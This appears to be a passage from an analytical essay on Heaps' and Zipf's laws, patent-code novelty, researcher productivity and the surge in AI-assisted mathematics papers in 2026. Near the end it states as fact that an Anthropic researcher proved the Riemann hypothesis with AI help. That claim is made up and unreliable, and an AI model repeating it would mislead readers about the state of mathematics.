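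The same correction changed some results on real data. The standard test rejected the proposed law for earthquake magnitudes, but the corrected one did not. For the words of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, the result for Zipf's law became uncertain. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) adds that data from complex systems violate independence in virtually every case of interest. The correction also makes the test less powerful. Since 245 observations are rarely enough to distinguish a power law from a log-normal, failing to reject Zipf's law is weak support for it.

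The result can also depend on which form of Zipf's law we fit. One form gives the frequency of the element at each rank, and the other gives the number of elements with each frequency. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) shows that a power law in one form is not quite a power law in the other, and it recommends fitting the distribution of frequencies. Ranks come from sorting the data, which makes neighbouring points depend on each other and can make a power law harder to reject.

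Holehouse and colleagues show that if large functions grow less than in proportion to their size, the number of functions of each size still follows a power law, but frequency by rank does not. Frequency falls as a power of (c − R), where c is a constant and R is the rank, and reaches zero at a finite rank. On logarithmic axes, this curve can look much like the bent Zipf curves of real data.

### Short sequences and bent rankings

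The sum that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues use shows how slowly a sequence can approach its limiting β. When α is exactly 1, it becomes

t ≈ D·(log D + 0.577).

In the long run β is 1, but the slope on logarithmic axes is only 0.88 when D is 1,000, after about 7,500 events, and 0.94 when D is a million, after 14 million events. Someone measuring these slopes could report two different Heaps exponents for the same process. *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) finds a similar bend when words come at random from a fixed vocabulary, and the bend is weaker when α is larger.

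The rank-frequency curve may also change slope, as it does in the Gutenberg corpus, where the plain urn model matches only the rare words. Tria and colleagues expect that reproducing both slopes will require a hierarchical model, which links the word frequencies of different books.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives both laws from another source, texts generated by random grammars. The exponents change with the size of the text and the range of frequencies. In the middle of the ranking, a curve with α = 1 fits over only about a factor of five in rank. A study of that range alone could report the textbook Zipf's law, although this exponent does not hold over the whole ranking.

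These effects make small differences in exponents unreliable as evidence for one model over another. A measured β of 0.9 could come from an urn with ν/ρ = 0.9 or from a ranking with α = 1 in a text too short for β to approach its limiting value.

### What the tests can say about calendar time

Like the two laws, all of these tests use only the order of events, so the dates of the events do not affect the results. Taylor's law compares sequences after the same number of events, and gap lengths are counts of repeats.

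The data used so far could not reveal long-run acceleration. The GitHub sequence covers only January 2015 and the Twitter sequence only one week of January 2013, and a single urn does best on these two sources. The Gutenberg books have no usable dates, so Santoro and colleagues joined them in random order.

Passing the tests would still show how the chance of a novelty falls as events accumulate, which is one of the two factors in the number of novelties per year. Taylor's law could also help test the idea that novelties attract explorers. Suppose β is ½, the number of explorers is proportional to D, and each explorer works at a steady pace. A field that by luck has 10 per cent more novelties than another after the same number of events will then attract more people, and by any later date it will have about 21 per cent more events and novelties. If budgets set elsewhere determined the number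 of explorers, the lead in novelties would stay at 10 per cent. Checking this would require dated records from many separate fields with similar funding.

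## What counts as a novelty, and how the exponent depends on it

Measuring β requires first deciding what counts as an element. In patent data, that choice can determine whether novelties almost disappear over time or remain a constant share of events.

### Five patents counted twice

The US patent office describes each invention with one or more technology codes. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with five imaginary patents.

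| Patent | Codes | Distinct codes so far | New combination? | Distinct combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 2 | yes | 2 |
| 3 | A, B | 2 | no | 2 |
| 4 | C, D, E | 5 | yes | 3 |
| 5 | E | 5 | yes | 4 |

Patent 5 has no new code, but it counts as a new combination because no earlier patent had E alone.

In real records the two counts differ greatly. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (Lafond and Kim, 2017) reports around 10 million patents and about 161,000 codes in the US system. The European patents and the papers in the table come from *The gold-rush effect*, in which Bellina and colleagues count 71,782 codes for the patents and 35,026 keywords for the papers.

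| Record | New codes or keywords per 100 events | New combinations per 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| US patents since 1790 | about 2 | 60 |
| European patents, 1980–2020 | 5 | 47 |
| Papers in mathematics, physics and astronomy, 1980–2020 | 0.5 | 27 |

### Codes grow as the logarithm of patents

Until about 1870, the numbers of US patents, codes and combinations of codes grew exponentially together. After that, the number of codes grew much more slowly, while patents and combinations kept growing. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), Bellina and colleagues derive this slowdown from the idea that patents combine codes.

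Let D be the number of codes and t the number of patents. Suppose, as in the paper's model of historical milestones, that a combination of i codes succeeds with probability p^i. The number of patents that arrive per new code is then

dt/dD = Σ p^i·C(D, i) ≈ e^(kD), with k = log(1+p).

Starting from no codes and no patents, the solution is

t = (e^(kD) − 1)/k, or D = (1/k)·log(1 + kt).

The number of codes therefore grows as the logarithm of the number of patents. If patents grow exponentially, the number of codes increases by a constant amount each year, as Bellina and colleagues found up to 1980. Their fitted k of 4.18 × 10⁻⁵ means that each doubling of the patent total adds about 16,600 codes. In 2020, with 160,586 codes, the formula gives about 821 patents for each new code.

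With θ = 1/k, or about 23,900, the formula for D in this derivation is exactly that of Hoppe's urn, in which one novelty does not make another more likely, so the curve does not reveal the combinations. Logarithmic growth can also occur when triggering fades. In the time-dependent urn of Bellina and colleagues from 2024, with constant reinforcement, D grows as log t if ν falls faster than 1/D, and as the square of log t if ν falls as 1/√D.

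The sizes of the combinations give an independent check on the formula. The single-code term in the sum is pD, which in 2020 is 6.7 out of 821, so the formula predicts that fewer than 1 per cent of new patents have only one code. Youn and colleagues found about 12 per cent. The share was nearly half in the nineteenth century, which the formula matches when there are about 30,000 codes. The formula correctly predicts that the share falls, but the fall it predicts is much too large.

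The two papers also give different dates for the codes. Youn and colleagues put the number of codes at about 150,000 by the late nineteenth century, which leaves only about 11,000 for the period since. Adding those 11,000 would raise the formula's patents per new code only about 1.6-fold. If their dating is right, new codes cannot explain a century of exponential growth in patents.

### Classifications that change the past

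Part of the slowdown in new codes comes from record-keeping. When the patent office creates a code, it also applies it to older patents. A code created in 1990 can therefore seem to date from 1890 if it fits a patent from that year.

Lafond and Kim measured this effect for the roughly 500 main patent classes, which are broader than codes. They compared the classes that existed at each date with a reconstruction based on today's classes. In the reconstruction, most classes appear in the nineteenth century and few afterwards, although the patent office set up every class in use in 2015 after 1899. The historical count grew by about two and a half classes a year, and its relation to the number of patents is compatible with Heaps' law, but the reconstructed count does not follow the law over the long run.

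Even the historical result is approximate. If patents grow exponentially, a class count that rises by a constant amount each year grows as the logarithm of the patent total, not as a power of it. With only a few hundred classes, it is hard to tell logarithmic growth from a power law.

The number of classes also depends on how the patent office organises its work. It had 22 classes in 1838 and 36 in 1868, and the commissioner explained that some subjects needed splitting for "a proper apportionment of work among the corps of examiners". By the time of Lafond and Kim's study, 40 per cent of the patents granted in 1976 had moved to a different main class. Lafond and Kim reproduce the historical and reconstructed curves with a model in which large classes attract more patents and any class may split.

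Youn and colleagues used retroactive codes, and the nearly identical total in Bellina and colleagues' paper suggests they did too. Both code curves probably place novelties too early, then, and exaggerate the later slowdown. The office has since discontinued this classification, so the figure of 821 patents per new code describes a fitted curve, not how often examiners now create codes.

### Combinations keep pace with patents

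The number of distinct combinations of codes has grown in proportion to the number of patents. Youn and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of patents use a set of codes that no earlier patent used, and that this share has hardly changed in almost two hundred years.

The Yule–Simon model produces a constant share of novelties without triggering. If its probability of a novelty is 0.6, the share of combinations used more than x times should fall as x^(−2.5). The guide line that Youn and colleagues draw through the tail has a slope of −2.4. But the same line fits the individual codes, which grew quite differently, so the match may be a coincidence. The model also gives the oldest elements a large advantage, but Youn and colleagues found hardly any such advantage among codes.

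The urn with triggering can also produce these numbers if ν is well above ρ. A slope of −2.4 corresponds to a Zipf exponent α of about 0.42, and the share of novelties in such an urn can reach at most 1 − α, or 58 per cent. That would suit the explorer model, whose growth is truly exponential only when the share of novelties settles at a constant. Yet Bellina and colleagues set ν equal to ρ for European patents, because their ranking has an α close to 1. Two patent records with the same kind of unit thus point to different regimes, possibly because they cover different periods or use different classifications.

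If the number of codes grows only logarithmically and the number of codes per patent is limited, the number of possible combinations grows more slowly than any power of t, so combinations cannot keep pace with patents forever. But 161,000 codes already allow about 13 billion pairs, so this limit is too distant to affect a record of 10 million patents.

Many combinations mean little, which is their weakness as a unit of novelty. The patent for the recombinant DNA technique has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class, and adds one to the count. A patent that merely drops a code from an existing set also adds one.

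*Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It takes pairs of codes that had never occurred together, calculates how often each would occur if codes were assigned at random, and counts as innovations only the pairs whose actual frequency most exceeds that number. In the main test, these are 5 in every 100,000 candidates. A language model trained on earlier patents ranked a pair that later passed this test above one that did not about 94 per cent of the time, and its accuracy rose slightly as the standard became stricter. For pairs that first occurred together in 2023, the texts around the two codes were already unusually similar in 2006.

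This is good evidence that the screened pairs reflect real technical convergence and not just the growing volume of patents. It does not give a value of β, because Fenoaltea and colleagues fix in advance the share of pairs that count. With a fixed threshold for the excess over chance, researchers could plot a growth curve and could test whether the constant 60 per cent comes mostly from accidental combinations.

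### New words in science

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counted distinct phrases in the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. A phrase has up to three words, so "mass-energy equivalence" counts separately from "mass" and "energy". For each period, she drew samples of 10,000 phrases, each from about 3,000 articles, and counted the distinct ones. Over 60 to 130 years, the number of articles per year rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the number of distinct phrases per sample rose only by a factor of a few.

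The linear growth of ideas is not comparable with the exponential growth of papers, so it does not show a slowdown like that of patent codes. The number of papers is a yearly total, while the number of phrases comes from a sample of fixed size and can never exceed 10,000, however much science grows. The number of phrases is also not D, because each sample starts from zero. If two successive samples contained the same 4,000 phrases, the count would be 4,000 for both, although the second contained nothing new.

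If phrases kept the same frequencies over time, the score would stay constant while D followed Heaps' law. A rising score means that articles in a batch overlap less than they used to, which is not a sign of exhaustion. The score also changes independently of output. American physicists published only a fifth as many papers during the Second World War, but the field did not become narrower. It broadened fastest in the 1970s, when output stagnated.

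*Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) found the same pattern in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on computational linguistics, where the number of papers grew exponentially and the number of distinct scientific terms per sample grew more slowly. It also criticizes Milojević's method for giving every phrase the same weight, and proposes giving more weight to fresh and informative terms.

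Milojević considers keywords a worse unit than title phrases because they often come from a controlled list that journals and indexers are slow to update. *The gold-rush effect*, by Bellina and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by using sets of keywords. Its 35,026 keywords form over 600 million possible pairs, so new sets can keep appearing long after new keywords have become rare. But while its growth curve for papers counts sets of keywords, its frequency ranking, as described, seems to cover single keywords. A model that matches both would then match Heaps' law for one unit and Zipf's law for another.

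### Pairs, triples and a rising exponent

The same ambiguity exists in sequences without any classification. In the sentence about the cat and the dog, all eight groups of three adjacent words are new. Longer groups are nearly always new, so any sequence can have an exponent close to 1 if the groups are long enough.

*The dynamics of higher-order novelties* measures the exponents for single items (β₁), pairs (β₂) and triples (β₃) in the songs played by 807 Last.fm listeners, in 19,622 Gutenberg books and in the titles from 18,909 scientific journals. The exponents rise with the length of the group in all three collections, but by different amounts. Listeners have the highest average exponent for single songs and for pairs but the lowest for triples, so whether listeners explore more than writers depends on the unit. For a given β₁, β₂ varies most among listeners, perhaps because some play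 songs in a habitual order and others shuffle them.

The urn with triggering does not reproduce these differences. Colours in the urn follow Zipf's law and successive draws are nearly independent, so a pair with ranks R₁ and R₂ has probably appeared if the product R₁·R₂ is below about t^β. The number of such pairs grows roughly as t^β·log t. On logarithmic axes the slope is therefore about β + 1/log t, which is only about 0.09 above β after 100,000 draws and keeps falling towards it. Consistent with this, β₂ was slightly above β₁ in the paper's simulations for every ratio of ν to ρ. The urn with semantic triggering and a reinforced walk on a fixed network also failed to reproduce the differences.

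The paper's own model is a walk on a growing network. The first visit to an idea adds ν₁+1 new ideas next to it, and the first use of any link adds ν₂+1 links to ideas already known. With ρ = 10, ν₁ = 10 and ν₂ = 15, the model has a β₁ of 0.56 and a β₂ of 0.87. Fitted values of ν₂ are above ν₁ for most books, as expected of writers who mainly recombine familiar words. Last.fm listeners mostly have large values of ν₁. The fit is close, but this is a weak test because the model has two adjustable parameters to match two exponents.

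### Counting only improvements

None of these units depends on how good a novelty is. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, instead count records, which are attempts that beat every earlier attempt at the same task. They collected 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine systems.

| System | Tasks | Attempts per task, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 14,400 |
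| Kaggle data-science contests | 2,067 | 2,800 |
| Contests on hard computing problems | 19 | 2,400 |
| Families of superconductors | 33 | 1,200 |
| TopCoder data-science matches | 414 | 460 |
| Biomedical prediction challenges | 70 | 220 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 27 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 25 |

If attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, as in Jones's recipe model, the number of records after n attempts would grow as log n. If each attempt had a constant chance of beating the best so far, the number would grow in proportion to n. In all nine systems, growth is between these two rates. Records also come in bursts, and a long wait since the last record tends to mean a long wait for the next.

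Yin and Wang explain this with two kinds of attempt. A radical attempt replaces every component of a solution at random. An incremental one keeps the best solution so far and tries a new version of one component, moving on to the next component after each success. A component that nobody has improved for a while is hard to improve, but the next one may be easier. If a fixed share of attempts is incremental, however small, the number of records grows as n/log n.

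D also grows this way in the urn with ν = ρ, though by a different mechanism. Yin and Wang list the urn among the models that cannot reproduce all their findings together. That seems too harsh, because an urn with ν below ρ also has growth between logarithmic and linear, long gaps, and runs that stay ahead or behind. The data are also too short to establish the exact form of growth. The slope of n/log n on logarithmic axes is 0.78 at 100 attempts and 0.89 at 10,000, so it could easily be mistaken for Heaps' law, and three of the nine systems have fewer than 40 attempts per task.

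Some of the computing contests provide a more convincing test of the mechanism. Participants could see each other's solutions only after two days, and open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed ones over the same interval. In closed data-science contests, the chance that the current leader sets a new record falls slowly, roughly as 1/log n, while everyone else's falls roughly as 1/n. The pace of records therefore depends on who can see the best solution so far, as well as on how many better solutions remain.

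### What each unit implies for growth

If patents double every 15 years, whether novelties accelerate depends on which unit we count as a novelty. The explorer model's behavior also depends on this choice if each novelty attracts a fixed number of newcomers.

| How D grows with t | Example | New elements per year | Events in the explorer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As log t | US patent codes | constant | about τ·log τ |
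| As t/log t | Records, in Yin and Wang's model | double in slightly over 15 years | faster than any power of τ, slower than exponential |
| In proportion to t | US code combinations | double every 15 years | exponential |

With codes as novelties, the explorer model hardly accelerates. It grows exponentially only if novelties are combinations, or another unit with β close to 1, or if each new code increases the number of explorers by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed number. With D = θ·log(1 + t/θ), a fractional increase of 1/θ per code makes the number of explorers proportional to θ + t, and events then grow exponentially. The 2025 argument about codes and patents has the same form, with combinations in place of people.

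Each unit captures only part of discovery. Codes come closest to representing new kinds of technology, but examiners decide when to create them and then apply them retroactively. Combinations more closely track what inventors do, but they include trivial variations. Records measure improvement only on tasks with an agreed score. They leave out the invention of new tasks and count a tiny gain as much as a breakthrough.

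For the explorer model, the right unit of novelty is whatever draws people into a field. Engineers might change fields because of a new class of device or a sudden run of records, but they seem unlikely to do so because a patent has an unprecedented set of codes. Researchers could test this by comparing how well earlier counts of new codes, new combinations, screened pairs and records predict the number of newcomers in each field.

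## Are discoverers more productive or only more numerous?

The explorer model attributes all the growth in yearly output to the number of explorers. Bellina and colleagues support this by noting that output per active person stayed at about one patent or paper a year from 1980 to 2020. But their way of counting people gives a figure near one almost regardless of what those people do.

### A ratio that cannot fall below one

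The figure is a year's patents divided by the number of people who were the first-listed inventor on at least one of them. Anyone with no such patent that year is not counted, so the ratio can never be less than one.

Suppose that 1,000 inventors each patent once every ten years on average, at random times. In a typical year, about 95 of them produce 100 patents, or 1.05 per active inventor. If they all double their pace, about 181 of them produce 200 patents in a typical year, or 1.10 each. Every inventor has become twice as productive, but patents per active inventor have risen by only 5 per cent. The number of active inventors has nearly doubled, even though the total number of inventors has not changed.

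The patent data are close to this situation. Three quarters of the inventors appear only once in 41 years, and their single patents make up 47 per cent of the total, so counting inventors is not very different from counting patents. The problem is milder for papers, because the 55 per cent or so of authors who appear once wrote only 13 per cent of the papers. Authors who publish repeatedly do so about every year and a half. If they all doubled their pace, their ratio would rise from about 1.4 to 1.8. A flat line is therefore weak evidence of constant productivity for inventors and somewhat better evidence for authors.

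A sound test needs a denominator that includes people in the years when they produce nothing. Researchers can get one by following the same people for many years or by using employment statistics.

### The first fifteen years of 41,427 careers

Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, tracked the publications of individual researchers. They searched Web of Science, a database of journal articles, for authors with three initials, such as "Vleminckx-SGE", because two scientists rarely share such a name. This gave them 41,427 researchers in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand who published their first paper between 1900 and 1998. For each researcher, they counted every paper from the first fifteen years and included years without papers in the average.

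The number of papers per researcher held steady or rose in every discipline, but the number of co-authors rose faster. Researchers outside the arts and humanities had almost no co-authors at the start of the century and between two and seven per paper by the end. When Fanelli and Larivière divided each researcher's papers by the average number of co-authors, they found that output was highest in the first half of the century and declined overall. Researchers who started in 1998 were also first author on about two fewer papers than those who started in 1950.

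The exceptions include chemistry, where first-author output rose from about three papers to five between the cohorts of 1980 and 1998, and Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where it has tripled since the 1980s. It did not rise in the United States, Britain or Germany, which started from much higher rates.

The most likely errors in the data would make productivity appear to rise, so the absence of a rise is more convincing. Two people with the same name look like one prolific person, and this happens more often as science grows. The database also misses more of the older literature. The main limitation is that the sample includes only people who were still publishing fifteen years after their first paper. It therefore provides no evidence about people who publish once and leave, who are the majority in the patent and paper data.

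Molecular biology shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* covers alumni of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Three successive cohorts averaged 3.6 articles per researcher, although the number of authors on a typical article more than doubled between 1995 and 2020.

According to UNESCO's 2021 science report, the world had about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, 13.7 per cent more than in 2014. That is growth of 3.3 per cent a year, close to the average rates of 3.4 and 4.2 per cent for the explorer populations in the patent and paper data. Bellina and colleagues are therefore probably right that the growth up to 2020 came from an increasing number of people, though their own ratio is weak evidence for this.

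### Longer publication lists, fewer papers per person

Whether scientists have become more productive depends on how we divide the credit for joint papers. Suppose two researchers each write two papers a year. If each adds the other's name to every paper, both list four papers, but the field still gets four in total. Fractional counting credits each with half of every joint paper, so both still have two.

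Li and colleagues use this rule to split growth exactly into two parts:

papers = active authors × (papers per author ÷ authors per paper).

Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average active author in computer science went from 1.54 papers a year to 2.36. The number of authors per paper rose from 2.64 to 4.75, so each author's fractional output fell from 0.58 to 0.50. In terms of the explorer model with teams, events per person rose but people per event rose faster, so the field grew because it had many more authors.

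Fractional counting treats every paper as the same amount of work, although a paper by five people may well contain more than a paper by one. It also treats every listed author as a contributor. *Beyond genuine collaboration* argues that strategic co-authorship accounts for a significant part of the growth in author lists. If so, the number of contributors has grown less than the number of authors, and output per contributor has fallen less than the fractional figures imply.

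### Do novelties bring people in?

Bellina and colleagues assume that each novelty attracts newcomers, but they do not test it.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened in the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died in mid-career. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while articles by outsiders rose by about 8 per cent and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Scientists do move towards opportunity, but here the opportunity came from the death of a leading scientist rather than from a new discovery. The outsiders were also already scientists, so their move into the field did not increase the total number of researchers.

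The model requires novelties to enlarge the whole population. If a discovery only draws people from neighbouring fields, w rises in one field and falls in others, and total output does not accelerate.

The boom in artificial intelligence looks much more like a rush of researchers into a field. Contaldi (2026) reports that submissions to the artificial-intelligence category of the preprint server arXiv grew by 47 per cent a year between January 2022 and November 2025, compared with 8.1 per cent for papers outside computer science. Li and colleagues found that eight AI-related categories accounted for 70.5 per cent of the growth in computer-science papers on the server since 2010–2012. About three quarters of the authors who were new to computer science on arXiv had published something before. The largest group of these had already published in computer science elsewhere, and many of the others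 came from medicine, the life sciences or engineering. Much of the rush therefore consisted of existing researchers changing field, or just changing where they posted their papers.

The rival explanation is that education and money determine how many people do research. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, digitised about 1.6 million US patents, most of them from 1856 to 1945. Craftsmen dominated invention throughout the nineteenth century, and collaborators were often relatives. In the early 1920s, teams of engineers in company laboratories quickly began to replace them. Patents that combined technologies in radically new ways began to increase rapidly at the same time, and the laboratories produced a disproportionate share of them.

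Few people had expected companies to want inventors on the payroll. In 1885 the head of American Bell's patent department told the management that employing professional inventors would never pay. By the 1920s several things had changed:

- The share of Americans who finished secondary school rose from 6 per cent in 1900 to 30 per cent in 1930, and the share of 18-year-olds in higher education rose from 4 to 8 per cent between 1900 and 1920.
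- Mergers had created very large firms, which could spread the cost of an improvement over more sales.
- The British blockade in the First World War cut off German dyes and chemicals. After the war, the US government helped firms compete with their German rivals.

Hartog and colleagues tentatively treat schooling and large firms as favourable conditions that had built up over decades, and a new attitude to science as the likely trigger of the change. Novelties may still have influenced entry, since firms hired chemists partly because chemistry had become profitable. But this account suggests that institutions determined how many people could respond. The laboratories also seem to have caused some of the novelty, the reverse of the order in the explorer model.

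### Did language models raise output before 2026?

Language models could break the pattern by letting each person produce more. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector to flag abstracts written with a language model's help, and dated each author's adoption from their first flagged abstract. Adopters then posted 36 per cent more preprints than similar non-adopters on arXiv, 53 per cent more on the biology server bioRxiv, and 60 per cent more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

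Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper creates a false gain in output. Suppose an author writes at a steady average pace and a detector flags 30 per cent of the papers at random. The months before the first flagged paper contain only unflagged papers, so they show 70 per cent of the author's normal output, while later months show all of it. Output therefore appears to jump by 43 per cent, although the author's pace has not changed.

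Renault and colleagues confirmed the effect on real data. They flagged papers at random, flagged papers that used ordinary words such as "theory" or "from", reversed the detector, and repeated the analysis for 2020–2022, before ChatGPT existed. Every version produced a gain, some smaller than the original estimate and some larger.

*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) replies that the association survives in designs without this flaw, such as those that date adoption in one year and measure output in another. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether the tools raise productivity or more productive people are more likely to adopt them.

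The totals suggest that any early effect was small. If a third of the authors outside computer science had raised their output by 36 per cent over three years, yearly growth would have been nearly four percentage points higher. But Contaldi measured growth of 8.1 per cent, which is no faster than the server's long-run rate of about 9 per cent.

In computer science, authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their fractional output by 41.3 per cent, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year. But about 204,000 new authors, who averaged only 0.33, had joined by 2025, and the overall mean stayed at about 0.5. Part of the 41 per cent rise is probably ordinary career progress over those four years. The gains were also uneven: among authors previously in the top 5 per cent for first-author papers, the average rose by about a third, while the median stayed at two a year.

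### Mathematics in 2026

The pattern changed at the end of 2025, after the release of AI models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Contaldi finds a break in the growth of submissions outside computer science in February 2026 and one in mathematics in March. In September 2026 mathematicians posted more than twice as many papers as a year earlier.

| Mathematics papers on arXiv | September 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026 if the same people had simply written more |
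|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 | 8,203 |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 14,150 |
| Papers per distinct author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.21 |

Contaldi attributes 67 per cent of the growth to the larger number of authors, 18 per cent to higher output per author and 15 per cent to smaller teams. These shares do not show that the field gained people while individual productivity stayed steady, because the number of mathematicians cannot have risen by 64 per cent in a year, and output per author has the same lower limit as output per inventor.

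The last column shows the prediction for a fixed population. It assumes that about 43,100 people could post a mathematics paper, and that each appears as an author at random, on average 0.21 times a month. This reproduces the figures for September 2025. If the same people raise their average to 0.40, the rate needed to account for the 8,203 papers, 14,150 of them would appear in September 2026, which is more than actually did. Letting their rates vary widely, following a gamma distribution, changes the prediction by less than 1 per cent. The figures can therefore be explained without newcomers, though they do not prove that none arrived. Output per mathematician may have almost doubled under whole counting, and slightly more than doubled under fractional counting.

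Other evidence also points to individuals doing more. The share of mathematics papers with a single author had been about 29 per cent since 2022 but reached 37.7 per cent in September 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, single-author papers rose by 70 per cent in mathematics and 71 per cent in condensed-matter physics. They rose by 44 per cent even in quantitative biology, where the total number of papers fell. There was no shift towards single authors in experimental particle physics, where large collaborations report measurements. *Return of the solo author* (2026) dates the start of the trend to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out and the long decline in single authorship flattened or reversed. Both dates can be right if early tools only halted the decline and later ones reversed it.

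A few people submitting many papers cannot explain the increase. The number of authors with more than five mathematics papers in a month rose from 3 to 53, but their papers make up a minority of the increase. In October 2026 the server limited each submitter to two new papers a month, yet by 23 October it had received 31,672 papers across all fields, compared with 27,692 in the whole of October 2025.

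Contaldi's own paper is an example of the change. An AI model collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, and he estimates the work would otherwise have taken him at least a week.

### Counting solved problems instead of papers

More papers need not mean more discoveries. Submission counts don't measure quality, and a tool that writes quickly could fill a preprint server with papers that contribute little. The number of solved problems is a better measure, because others had already judged those problems worth solving.

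djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, an event without precedent in the history of science. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's internal models. Growth in the number of mathematicians cannot explain so sudden a change. By this measure the constancy of output per person, which had held for a century, is over in mathematics.

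The timing also counts against a gold rush in this case. The surge in mathematics papers began in March, about eight months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof cannot have caused it. Better tools are a more likely cause of both.

A count of solved problems is limited as a long-run measure because any fixed list of problems must run out, just as an urn with a fixed stock of colours runs out of new ones. A longer-lasting measure would have to include the new problems that the solutions raise.

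The 2026 results also make it unclear who counts as an explorer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a single OpenAI release in October with results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company's model had attempted. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, or about 1,100 hours for all 372, which is less than one person's working year. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was about 12,000 hours, or six to seven working years. If only people count as explorers, the number of events each produces (a in the explorer model) has jumped. If every running copy of a model counts as one, a may have changed much less, but w now depends on how many computers people build and how many copies they choose to run. Novelties might still attract these explorers, but they would do so by attracting investment.

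Meanwhile, Contaldi cites a 15 per cent fall in doctoral admissions at major US research universities for autumn 2026, which observers attribute mainly to cuts in federal research funding. This is weak evidence, since it covers one year in one country and includes all subjects. But the linear entry rule predicts a rise in newcomers in a year with so many discoveries, and a fall is what one would expect if budgets set their number. Established researchers who finish projects alone may also take on fewer students. In computer science, Li and colleagues found that first-time authors with an experienced co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those in teams made up only of newcomers.
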